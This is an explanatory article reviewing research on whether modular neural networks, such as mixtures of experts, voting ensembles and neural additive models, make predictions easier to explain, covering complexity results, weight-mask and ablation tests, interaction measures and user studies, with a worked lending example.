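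Interventions confirmed the labels in some of the clear cases. Blocking one expert for time words lowered the probability of such words by 34%, and blocking one for place names lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking randomly chosen experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because the model uses only about 1% of a layer's experts on any token, so a random one would seldom have run anyway. Rewriting the output direction of the place-name expert was a better check. It nearly halved the probability of place names on relevant prompts and changed nothing on others. Blocking experts for numbers and for connectives such as "Moreover" had almost no effect, since they rarely ran on the test prompts.

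Their router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and picks the nearest experts, so a person can read an expert's role partly from its position. The model predicts text slightly less well as a result. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 33.93, which is 3.6% higher than the 32.76 for the same kind of experts under an ordinary router. Experts under the ordinary router responded to comparable interventions, so the main benefit of the shared space is that an expert's position is easier to interpret. Both models have about 80 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

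Other designs use far more experts than usual. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) describes Monet, which divides a language model's feed-forward layers into 262,000 experts, each meant to represent a single concept, and MoE-X, which keeps most of the neurons inside each expert inactive. With so many experts, there is less need for unrelated topics to share one. But Lasy and colleagues note that making routing readable this way takes more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation, and more than successful open models normally have.

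Researchers can also train the router directly to send each task to a particular expert. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training left tasks spread over many experts, with or without a load-balancing penalty. With an added training signal, the router sent each task mostly to its own expert, and accuracy was similar. The method needs a list of tasks in advance, which general text doesn't supply, and it controls only where each task goes. Kim and colleagues caution that even experts with assigned roles may learn heavily overlapping representations, and the same could happen here.

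## Is it harder to compute an explanation for several simple models than for one?

Whether a label fits an expert is partly a matter of judgement. To avoid this, some researchers define exactly what an explanation must contain and then measure how much work a computer needs to find one. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given kind of explanation, if computing that explanation is a fundamentally easier problem. They used this definition to test common opinions and found that decision trees and linear models are indeed more interpretable than neural networks. Trees are more interpretable than linear models for some kinds of explanation and less interpretable for others. Bassan and colleagues applied the same definition to simple models that vote, in the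 paper on ensembles quoted at the start.

### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a lender gives 2 points for a steady job, 1 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 3 points. This rule is a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. An applicant with all three scores 4 points and is approved.

- A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are. "Steady job and savings" is one, because those 3 points are enough with or without a guarantor. The job alone isn't.
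- A minimum change is the smallest number of features that would have to differ to reverse the decision. Here it is one, since the applicant would have only 2 points without the job.
- A Shapley value is a feature's share of the credit for the decision. To calculate it, reveal the features one at a time, treat those still hidden as equally likely to be yes or no, and record how much each raises the chance of approval. The chance starts at 37.5%. The job raises it to 75% if revealed first, but from 50% to 100% if revealed after savings. Averaged over all six orders, the job adds 45.8 percentage points and the other two features add 8.3 each.

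Bassan and colleagues also study the related tasks of checking whether a proposed set of features is a sufficient reason and counting how often a set leads to the same decision. For example, the job alone leads to approval in three of four cases.

With three yes-or-no features, we can try all eight possible applicants. With 100, there are about 10³⁰, so a practical method has to avoid trying them all. For a linear classifier, we can check a proposed sufficient reason by giving every other feature the value that counts most against the decision and seeing whether the decision stays the same. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we add features, starting with those that could change the score most, until this check succeeds. For a decision tree, we check a proposed reason by following every branch compatible with its features and seeing whether they all end in the same decision.

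An explanation can be quick to compute and still be useless to a person. If a classifier has 10,000 equally weighted features and approves anyone with at least half of them, every sufficient reason for an approval lists at least 5,000 features. Barceló and colleagues therefore don't present their definition as the right notion of interpretability. Sufficient reasons also list only input features, so a correct one for a vote among ten modules doesn't mention the modules or describe what they compute.

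### What "NP-hard" means

Computer scientists usually call a method quick if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving every case of it would also give a quick method for every problem in NP.

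No one has found such a method or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026. Most computer scientists believe that there is no such method, and the hardness results below all assume this. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of an algebraic analogue, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a long-recognised "warmup" to the main question.

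Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a vote among many models is probably harder still, because it requires searching through sets of features, and even checking one set is hard.

All these results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, but many of the cases that arise in practice may be easy. Programs that solve logic problems already compute explanations for some tree ensembles.

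### What voting changes

The table summarises the results. "Hard" means that a quick method would also solve every NP problem quickly.

| Explanation | One tree | One linear classifier | Vote among many of either | Vote among a fixed number of trees | Vote among a fixed number of linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Quick | Quick | Hard | Quick | Hard from two |
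| Minimum change | Quick | Quick | Hard | Quick | Hard from two |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Quick | Harder still | Hard from one | Hard from two, harder still from five |
| Count how often a set gives the same decision | Quick | Hard | Hard | Quick | Hard from one |
| Shapley value | Quick | Hard | Hard | Quick | Hard from one |

Explanations are not always easy to compute, even for a single simple model. But every explanation problem that can be solved quickly for one model becomes hard when an unlimited number of models vote on the prediction.

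The proof for trees starts from a logical statement made of clauses, such as "(A and not B) or (B and C) or (not A and not C)". It is hard to decide whether a long statement of this form is true for every combination of values of its variables. Bassan and colleagues turn each clause into a small tree that votes yes when the clause is true. For n clauses, they add n − 1 trees that always vote yes. The example has three clauses, so it gets two such trees, and a single true clause then gives a majority of three votes out of five. Checking whether the vote is yes for every input is therefore the same as checking whether the statement is always true.

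The problem stays hard even when no clause mentions more than three features. Each tree then needs at most three tests, and a person could easily understand any of them. Shrinking the base models therefore doesn't help. Bassan and colleagues prove the same for linear classifiers and neural networks of a fixed small size, for all five kinds of explanation.

### Why two linear classifiers are enough

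Suppose four features add 3, 4, 6 and 8 to an applicant's total when present. One rule returns yes if the total is at least 10, and another returns yes if it is at most 10. A lender approves the applicant only if both rules return yes, which requires a total of exactly 10.

An applicant with none of the features has a total of 0 and is refused. Explaining that refusal means finding out whether any other combination of features would have been approved. The features worth 4 and 6 add up to 10, so the minimum change is two features. If the 4 were a 5, no combination would add up to 10. The lender would then refuse everyone, and the empty set would be a sufficient reason for the refusal, because no feature could change the decision.

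Each rule is easy to explain alone, since its extreme totals are easy to find. Together they pose the subset-sum problem: can some of these numbers add up to exactly this target? That problem is NP-hard. (Bassan and colleagues count a tie as a yes, so their proof uses the opposite rules, "below the target" and "above the target", and the vote is no only when the total hits the target exactly.)

The hardness result for two linear models depends on numbers with many digits. For a target of 10, a computer can go through the features once, keeping a list of the totals it can reach, and only the 11 totals from 0 to 10 matter. With 50-digit numbers, the list can double with every feature. The same method works for any two linear classifiers with small whole-number weights, if the computer keeps track of pairs of scores. Explaining a vote among many linear classifiers remains hard even with small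 weights, because a classifier for a logical clause needs only weights of 1, 0 and −1.

### A few trees are easier than many

A decision tree sorts all possible inputs into groups, one for each leaf, and gives every input in a group the same prediction. To explain a vote among k trees with m leaves each, a computer can check every way of choosing one leaf from each tree, at most mᵏ combinations. If k is fixed, this takes polynomial time, and four of the five kinds of explanation become tractable. Linear classifiers don't sort inputs into a short list of groups, so limiting the number of classifiers doesn't help in the same way.

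Bassan and colleagues conclude that explanations are easier to compute for a few deep trees than for many shallow ones. Three trees with 64 leaves each give at most 262,144 combinations of leaves. Twenty-four trees with eight leaves each have the same total number of leaves but give up to about 5 × 10²¹ combinations. For a random forest of 500 trees with 64 leaves each, the maximum has 904 digits, so the result offers little help with forests of the usual size. Under another standard assumption, no method can avoid an exponent that grows with the number of trees unless the number of leaves per tree is also limited.

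The exception is the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard to find even for one tree. A computer can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, but it may not be the smallest. For example, if five features give 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 points and approval requires 6, the three features worth 2 points are sufficient and none of them can be dropped, but the two worth 3 points are a smaller sufficient reason.

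The search doesn't get easier if a reason only has to make the decision very likely rather than guarantee it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding such a reason with no unnecessary parts is NP-hard even for a single decision tree.

### Neural networks that vote

The modules in most modular networks are neural networks, and a single neural network is already hard to explain in all five ways. Bassan and colleagues prove that combining networks by vote doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class. Adding a layer that counts the networks' votes turns them into one network that makes the same decisions. This conversion is quick, so a quick method for explaining one network would also explain the vote.

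This gives no reason to expect a modular network to be fundamentally harder to explain than an undivided one, but it also doesn't show that small modules help. A network with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight input combinations, so a person could list its output for each. Yet a vote among many such networks can still encode the logical statements described above. The problem also remains hard when a trained model replaces the fixed vote, provided that type of model can represent a majority vote.

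A network's depth may matter more than whether it is divided into modules. Using a finer classification that treats the number of changed features as small, Barceló and colleagues showed that minimum changes are easier to find for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36. The result depends on a further unproved assumption and limits the precision of the weights. Parallel five-layer modules joined by one more layer would form a six-layer network, so splitting a deep network into shallow parallel parts could make minimum changes easier to find, but an undivided six-layer network would have the same advantage.

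### Adding scores instead of votes

The difficulty with the two rules disappears if the combiner adds their raw scores. Let the first rule output the total minus 10 and the second output 10 minus the total. Their sum is zero for every applicant. In general,

(w₁·x + b₁) + (w₂·x + b₂) = (w₁ + w₂)·x + (b₁ + b₂),

so adding any number of linear scores gives one linear model, with the same shortcuts as before. In a vote, each classifier turns its score into yes or no before the combiner receives it, and this non-linear step creates the hard problem.

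The modules of a neural additive model are nonlinear, but each reads a different feature, so the lowest possible score is the sum of the modules' lowest outputs. A computer can find each module's lowest output separately. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that sufficient reasons and minimum changes are quick to compute for these models when every feature has only a few possible values. With continuous features, both can be hard to compute, because even finding the lowest output of a one-input network is hard in the worst case.

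When each feature has few possible values, Shapley values are quick to compute for an additive score but hard to compute for the yes-or-no decision based on it. The values can also differ between the two. In the lender's points system, the average score is 2, and the applicant with 4 points gets +1 from the job and +0.5 each from savings and the guarantor. The job accounts for half the credit for the score but 73% of the credit for the decision, because the threshold makes the features interact. *Additive Models Explained* suggests rounding the model's coefficients, which can make the calculation feasible for decisions too.

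In practice, the one-input networks are often small enough to analyse. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, to narrow down the lowest output each module could give if its feature changed within a set distance of its actual value. The method then ranks the features by how much each could lower the score and searches the ranking for the smallest sufficient reason. Once each module has been analysed separately, the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas an ordinary network can need exponentially many. In the paper's experiments, the method was faster and found smaller sufficient reasons than earlier algorithms that stop at any set from which no feature can be dropped.

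The plotted curves of an additive model can also mislead. A plot drawn from sampled points can miss a narrow dip deep enough to reverse the decision. Even if the plot is accurate, a reader who looks only at an applicant's exact values may overlook how the curves change near them. In a credit dataset, a reader could conclude that one feature alone guarantees a positive decision, although small changes in either of two others can reverse it.

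### When added modules share features

Adding the modules' outputs together no longer keeps the problem easy if the modules share input features. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a sum of such modules can be as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if each module has at most a fixed number of input features.

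They illustrate the difficulty with two modules and three yes-or-no features. The first module reads x₁ and x₂, the second reads x₂ and x₃, and the decision is positive if the total is at least zero. With x₁ and x₃ both fixed at 1, the outputs are:

| x₂ | First module | Second module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so x₁ and x₃ are a sufficient reason. But someone who analyses the modules separately finds that each can fall to −2, adds these to get −4, and wrongly concludes that x₂ could reverse the decision. Each minimum is correct for its own module, but the two can't occur together because one requires x₂ to be 0 and the other requires it to be 1.

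Refaeli and colleagues propose accepting this caution in exchange for speed. Their method counts a set as sufficient only if the decision stays the same when every module gets its own worst case. Any set that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, though it may be larger than necessary, as it would be here. On nine benchmarks, the method found much smaller reasons than the usual approach of dropping one feature at a time, and the models were much more accurate than plain additive ones. If the modules' features overlap only sparsely, a second algorithm can find the smallest ordinary sufficient reason. For designers who want such guarantees, limiting which features the modules share can therefore matter more than making each module small.

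## How can the claim be checked for a given network?

Checking whether a network's modules make its predictions easier to explain requires separate tests of the modules' functions, the combiner and people's understanding, because a network can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. If people have annotated what each module should output, the most direct way to check whether a module does what its name says is to compare its actual output with those annotations. The methods below also work without annotations.

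### Finding the weights a function needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, look for the weights that a trained network needs for a chosen function. Their tool is a weight mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. They learn the mask in four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a function, such as addition in a network that can add and multiply, and collect examples that need only that function.
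3. Give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. Training on the examples adjusts these probabilities, while a penalty pushes them all down, so a weight survives only if the function needs it.
4. Round each probability to "keep" or "remove". (Partly reduced weights could make the network compute something new.)

They then test the surviving weights on both the chosen function and another one. They also invert the mask, which removes those weights and keeps all the others. If the function has its own weights, the masked network can perform only that function and the inverted one can perform only the other.

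One of their tasks was to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, keeping the last two digits of each. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs. A random guess at either sum would be right 1% of the time.

| Network and mask | a + b correct | c + d correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, weights for a + b only | 100% | 1% |
| Recurrent, all other weights | 2% | 100% |
| Feed-forward, weights for a + b only | 100% | 1% |
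| Feed-forward, all other weights | 20% | 94% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in different weights. When a network had to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, the two operations shared weights mostly in the first and last layers. Sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the network had to compute. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to use separate weights for different functions but don't tend to reuse weights for the same function. Someone who works out how one adder in a network operates may therefore have explained only some of the network's additions.

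Masks can also reveal that a part handles fewer cases than its name suggests. In a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into moves, the researchers trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only on its own. The mask removed almost half of the last-layer weights for the jump move in a recurrent network, and the network then did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The removed weights served particular combinations, although the same rules govern all the commands.

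The researchers trained a mask for an image classifier, using no pictures of airplanes. The remaining network did much worse on airplanes and only slightly worse on other classes. It often mistook airplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds, so the shared weights may detect the background.

If a network passes both halves of the mask test, the surviving weights are enough for the function and the rest can't perform it alone. The test doesn't explain how the surviving weights work. It also needs a control because, as Béna and Goodman (2021) point out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, masks can find working subnetworks even in networks with random, untrained weights. They compared masks on trained and untrained networks, and those on trained networks performed substantially better.

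### Separate modules can still share their work

Béna and Goodman used masks to test whether two separately wired modules also had separate functions. Each module had 100 neurons and received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module therefore needed only one bit from the other, indicating whether the other's digit was odd or even.

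For each digit, the researchers trained a mask that kept 5% of the weights and counted how many of these lay in each module. A module's specialisation score is (own − other) / (own + other). A module that holds 80% of the weights kept for its own digit and 20% of those kept for the other digit scores 0.6.

They then varied the number of connections between the modules. Specialisation by the mask measure didn't rise much until fewer than about 11% of the possible connections were present. By two other measures, it began to rise only below 1% (fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction). A diagram of a network with 2,000 such connections would still show two distinct modules, but both would probably be processing both digits.

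One of the other measures used a probe, a small model trained to read certain information from a module. A probe with access to all of a module's neurons could recognise digits very well even if the module's weights were random, because the neurons still carried so much of the information in the image. The researchers therefore made each module pass its output through only five neurons and probed those. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the module, but not that the combiner uses it.

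Béna and Goodman (2025) extended the experiment to other designs in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. When both modules received both digits, they specialised much less, and any specialisation appeared mainly when each module was too small to recognise both digits alone. They also specialised less when the two digits were often the same. While the network ran, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange a lot of information, so a module can pass a test of specialisation at one step and fail it at the next.

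### Removing and swapping modules

Ablation tests whether a prediction depends on a module by removing that module, but backup computation elsewhere in the network can hide the dependence. Suppose the combiner outputs the larger of two module outputs, and both are 3. Removing either module leaves the prediction at 3, so each seems unnecessary, but removing both lowers it to 0. Removing modules in pairs reveals such backup, because the prediction changes more than the sum of the changes from removing each module alone. Detecting backup spread over ten modules would require removing larger groups.

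Another part of the network can also take over a module's job after the module is removed. If the router replaces a removed expert with the next-best one, the change in the prediction measures the difference between the two experts, not what the removed expert contributed. Béna and Goodman note the same problem in neuroscience, where damage to one brain area at a time can be a misleading guide to that area's function, even in double dissociations. A small effect after ablation therefore doesn't show that the module is unused, though a large effect does show that the network as built depends on it.

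Swapping replaces a module's output with the output it gave for a different input, to test whether the combiner uses that output as the module's name suggests. Suppose two modules recognise digits, and the combiner names the first digit if both are odd or both are even, and the second otherwise. For a 3 and a 7, the answer is 3. If we swap in the second module's output for a 5, the answer should stay 3. If we swap in its output for a 4, the answer should become 4. If the network gives the expected answers across many such swaps, that is good evidence that the combiner treats the outputs as digits, at least for the digits and handwriting tested.

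Hu and colleagues ran a related check on their network's display. At each step, the network takes a weighted average of all its modules' outputs, but the display shows only the module with the largest weight. When they made the network use only that module, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0% in the version trained on answers alone, and from 96.5% to 94.8% in the version trained on human-written sequences. The displayed modules therefore account for most of the network's accuracy, but this doesn't establish that a module does what its name suggests, such as that "Find" locates objects.

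### Removing the interactions from a prediction

To test the combination, we can remove every interaction from a network's predictions and see how much accuracy survives. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, did this for models that take a text and an image. They run the model on every pairing of the texts and images in a test set, including pairs that don't belong together. For text t and image v, the new score is

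(average score of t with every image) + (average score of v with every text) − (average score of all pairs).

The result is a sum of one term for the text and one for the image. Hessel and Lee prove that no other such sum has a lower squared error against the model's scores over all the pairings. They call the method an additive projection.

They first tried it on artificial data that can be classified only by combining the two inputs. Two models that were right at least 99% of the time fell to about 50%, which is chance. They then applied it to real tasks:

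| Task (measure) | Best model | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images, VQA2 (accuracy) | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| Questions about images, GQA (accuracy) | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| How a tweet's image relates to its text (F1) | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Purpose of an Instagram post (AUC) | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Sentiment of a tweet (accuracy) | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Popularity of a Reddit post (accuracy) | 64.2 | 64.1 |

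The questions in VQA2 and GQA were balanced so that neither the text nor the image alone should be enough to answer them. On seven tasks without such balancing, replacing the model with its projection lowered the score by more than a fraction of a point only on the first tweet task. On the other six, the model and its projection chose the same answer in over 95% of cases, about as often as two copies of the model trained from different random starts.

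The tweet sentiment task shows why comparing two models isn't enough. A linear model, which can't represent interactions between text and image, scored 76.1, almost five points below the best model. The projection also has no such interactions, yet it scored 80.7. The best model's advantage must therefore come from better processing of the text or the image alone, not from interactions between them.

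The same method works for modules. We can record each module's output for 500 cases and run the combiner on all 250,000 pairings, which takes little compute if the combiner is small. If accuracy stays about the same after projection, explaining each module separately is enough to predict about as well as the network does on those data. A lender could even replace the network with the projection, which would make each module's share of the score exact. But the projection doesn't make either term interpretable, and the text term in the tweet model is still an opaque function of the whole text.

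Passing the check on one dataset also doesn't show that a network would pass on another. Hessel and Lee stress that their results concern particular models on particular data. They sampled over five million logical functions of six yes-or-no variables, three from each input, and an additive model could not perfectly reproduce any of them. Accuracy is also an average, so it may hardly change even if a few people's decisions depend on an interaction. Comparing the two sets of predictions case by case identifies those decisions.

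*MultiViz* (2022), a set of tools for inspecting such models, uses the projection to measure interaction across a whole dataset. It also tests single cases with the mixed second derivative, which measures how the effect of one input changes as the other changes. This derivative is zero for an additive function. But the test can miss interactions in combiners built from ReLU units. The combiner max(0, zA + zB − 4) consists of two flat pieces joined at a crease, so its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except on the crease, even though its output can be pure interaction.

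### Measuring the share of interaction

The projection shows whether interactions matter for accuracy. To find how much of the score itself comes from them, we can run the combiner four times on each case: with both modules' real outputs (v₁₂), with only the first module's (v₁), with only the second's (v₂), and with neither (v₀). Baseline values stand in for the missing outputs. The four-point interaction is I = v₁₂ − v₁ − v₂ + v₀, and its share over all cases is

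sum of |I| / sum of (|v₁ − v₀| + |v₂ − v₀| + |I|).

*MSCR* (2026) defines a module's main effect as its Shapley value minus its interactions. For two modules, this equals the differences in this formula. Taking absolute values before adding up the cases prevents an interaction of +1 for one applicant from cancelling out an interaction of −1 for another.

Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, used a measure of this kind on networks that predict the survival of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. One encoder processes images of tissue and another processes gene activity. The researchers tried four combiners, including one that multiplies the encoders' outputs together. The share of interaction was only 3–5% with each of them, and the most accurate combiners relied on it no more than the weakest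 did. (Their printed formula counts only half of I, so the share would be roughly twice as large by the definition above.)

They also checked the measure on cases with known answers. It gave zero for a model that only adds two scores, and 99.7% on artificial data where the outcome depended entirely on the combination. The result depended heavily on the baseline, meaning the values that replaced the missing output. With one combiner, the share was 3.0% with average values, 3.5% with another patient's values, and 12.1% with zeros. The combiner had probably never received anything like a vector of zeros, so most of that 12.1% comes from the test, not from how the network handles patient data.

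The share was low on average, but it varied between patients by about as much as its average, so for some patients it must have been much higher than 5%. Even where the share is low, a doctor can learn how much the tissue images added to the predicted risk, but not which image features the encoder used.

Small test sets are another problem. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that with 686 cases in one dataset and 138 in another, the estimates were too noisy to compare training methods. That paper and *MSCR* both treat a higher share as a success, because the goal is for networks to use what the inputs reveal only in combination. For explaining each module separately, a lower share is better.

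### Tests with people

A network can pass all these tests and still confuse people. Hu and colleagues found that people rated the steps of their modular networks much clearer than those of the non-modular MAC, but were not reliably better at predicting the modular networks' failures than MAC's. The clarity ratings are harder to interpret because MAC was the most accurate of the networks and always displayed 12 steps, more than the modular networks used on average. Its explanations may have seemed less clear partly because they were longer.

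The failure test was too small to be conclusive. Its margins of error of about 7 points imply roughly 200 judgements per network, and reliably detecting a true difference of 6 points would take about 1,000.

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, in *InterpretCC*, asked 56 teachers to rate explanations of whether four students would pass an online course. They compared four models:

- a neural additive model;
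- SENN, which learns its own concepts and weights them;
- group routing, a mixture of experts in which each expert reads one named group of features, such as those about regularity or effort;
- feature gating, which selects a few features for each student and gives them to one predictive model, which can be a black box.

The teachers rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The overall score weights all five by the importance the teachers gave them.

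| Model | Usefulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 3.25 | 3.18 | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| SENN | 3.30 | 3.76 | 2.82 | 3.38 |
| Group routing | 3.53 | 3.10 | 3.72 | 3.41 |
| Feature gating | 3.88 | 3.67 | 3.68 | 3.78 |

The teachers liked feature gating best, although it doesn't divide the prediction among experts. Group routing, which does divide it, scored about the same overall as SENN. The teachers may have valued feature gating's short list of relevant features, since it used only about 10% of the 45 available. The study didn't include an ordinary network with an explanation added afterwards or test whether the teachers understood the models correctly. Swamy and colleagues had to rework the explanations from SENN and the additive model considerably for a non-technical audience, and they acknowledge that presentation may have affected the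 ratings.

Xin and colleagues showed 15 people the weights that their mixture of experts gave to its experts for 20 films each. In 70.4% of the 300 ratings, people said the weights mostly or completely made sense. The study didn't compare these weights with another model's or with random ones, so we don't know how often people would have found arbitrary weights sensible too. The ratings also measure only whether the weights seem plausible. In a version of the same design, Kim and colleagues found that the synergy expert got less than an equal share of the weight on tasks that required synergy.

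The closest comparison at similar accuracy is *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026), a study of a robot that talks with groups of people. It compared a flat network, which chooses what kind of remark to make and whom to address in a single step, with a hierarchical one that makes these choices in stages. Each stage has its own layers, which also receive the previous stage's internal vector. The hierarchy had no significant effect on accuracy.

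Twenty people then watched clips of the robot and read explanations of its choices. When shown both explanations for the same clip, they preferred the hierarchical one 45 times and the flat one 23 times. In the other 12 cases, they found both or neither acceptable. Satisfaction ratings were slightly higher for the hierarchical explanations (3.59 against 3.34), but the difference was not statistically significant. People predicted the robot's actions no better with either type of explanation than with none.

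Nigro and colleagues suggest that the prediction task was hard because several choices were often reasonable. The explanations were also indirect, because the researchers fitted decision trees to imitate the networks and used a language model to put the trees' tests into words. The study therefore shows that people prefer an explanation in stages, but it can't show that the stages make the network itself easier to understand.

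### A worked order of checks

Suppose a lender has a two-module loan network and wants to know whether it is easier to explain than a single network. The income module reads only the income fields of an application, the debt module reads only the debt fields, and each outputs one number. A non-linear combiner turns the two numbers into a score, and the lender approves scores above zero. Low and high earners with low and high debts form four groups of equal size. (All the numbers that follow are invented.)

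Both networks predict correctly for 90% of applicants in every group. If one were more accurate, its explanations might differ only because it had learned more.

Both modules' names pass the check, since the debt module's output has a correlation of 0.95 with a credit agency's measure of debt and the income module's has a correlation of 0.96 with verified income. The lender doesn't need weight masks because neither module can read the other's fields. If both read the whole application, the lender would use masks next, with an untrained copy of the network as a control.

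When the lender replaces each applicant's debt output with that of a randomly chosen applicant, accuracy falls to 70%. Swapping the income output has the same effect, and swapping both lowers accuracy to 60%. Accuracy therefore depends on both modules. The joint loss of 30 points is less than the sum of the two separate 20-point losses, so there is no sign that either module backs up the other.

**Combination.** The lender now looks at the scores:

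| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| **Low income** | 1 | −3 |
| **High income** | 1 | 3 |

Higher debt lowers the score of low earners by 4 but raises the score of high earners by 2, perhaps because their debts are mostly mortgages. The interaction is 3 − (−3) − 1 + 1 = 6, larger than either effect of debt. In the additive projection, applicants with low income and low debt score −1 + 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. Only this group's decision changes, from approval to refusal. Its accuracy drops from 90% to 10%, which lowers overall accuracy to 70%, so the combination fails even though each module passed alone.

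The lender can run the same projection on the single network by pairing one applicant's income fields with another's debt fields. If its accuracy also falls to 70%, the interaction probably reflects how income and debt relate to repayment, and splitting the network neither caused nor removed it. If its accuracy stays at 88%, the modular network relies on an interaction that an equally accurate model does not need.

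Suppose the single network also fell to 70%. The lender asks people whether higher debt would raise or lower a given applicant's score, with 200 questions about each network, half of them about high earners. For the modular network, people who know only that the debt module measures debt always answer "lower", which is wrong for every high earner, so they are right half the time. People who also see the table of four scores are right 95% of the time. A similar table for the single network can show only averages, because applicants with the same total debt may get different scores depending on which debts they have, and people who use it are right 80% of the time. With these results, the modular network would be easier to explain, because it reduces each set of fields to one named number and the table shows how the combiner uses the two numbers together.
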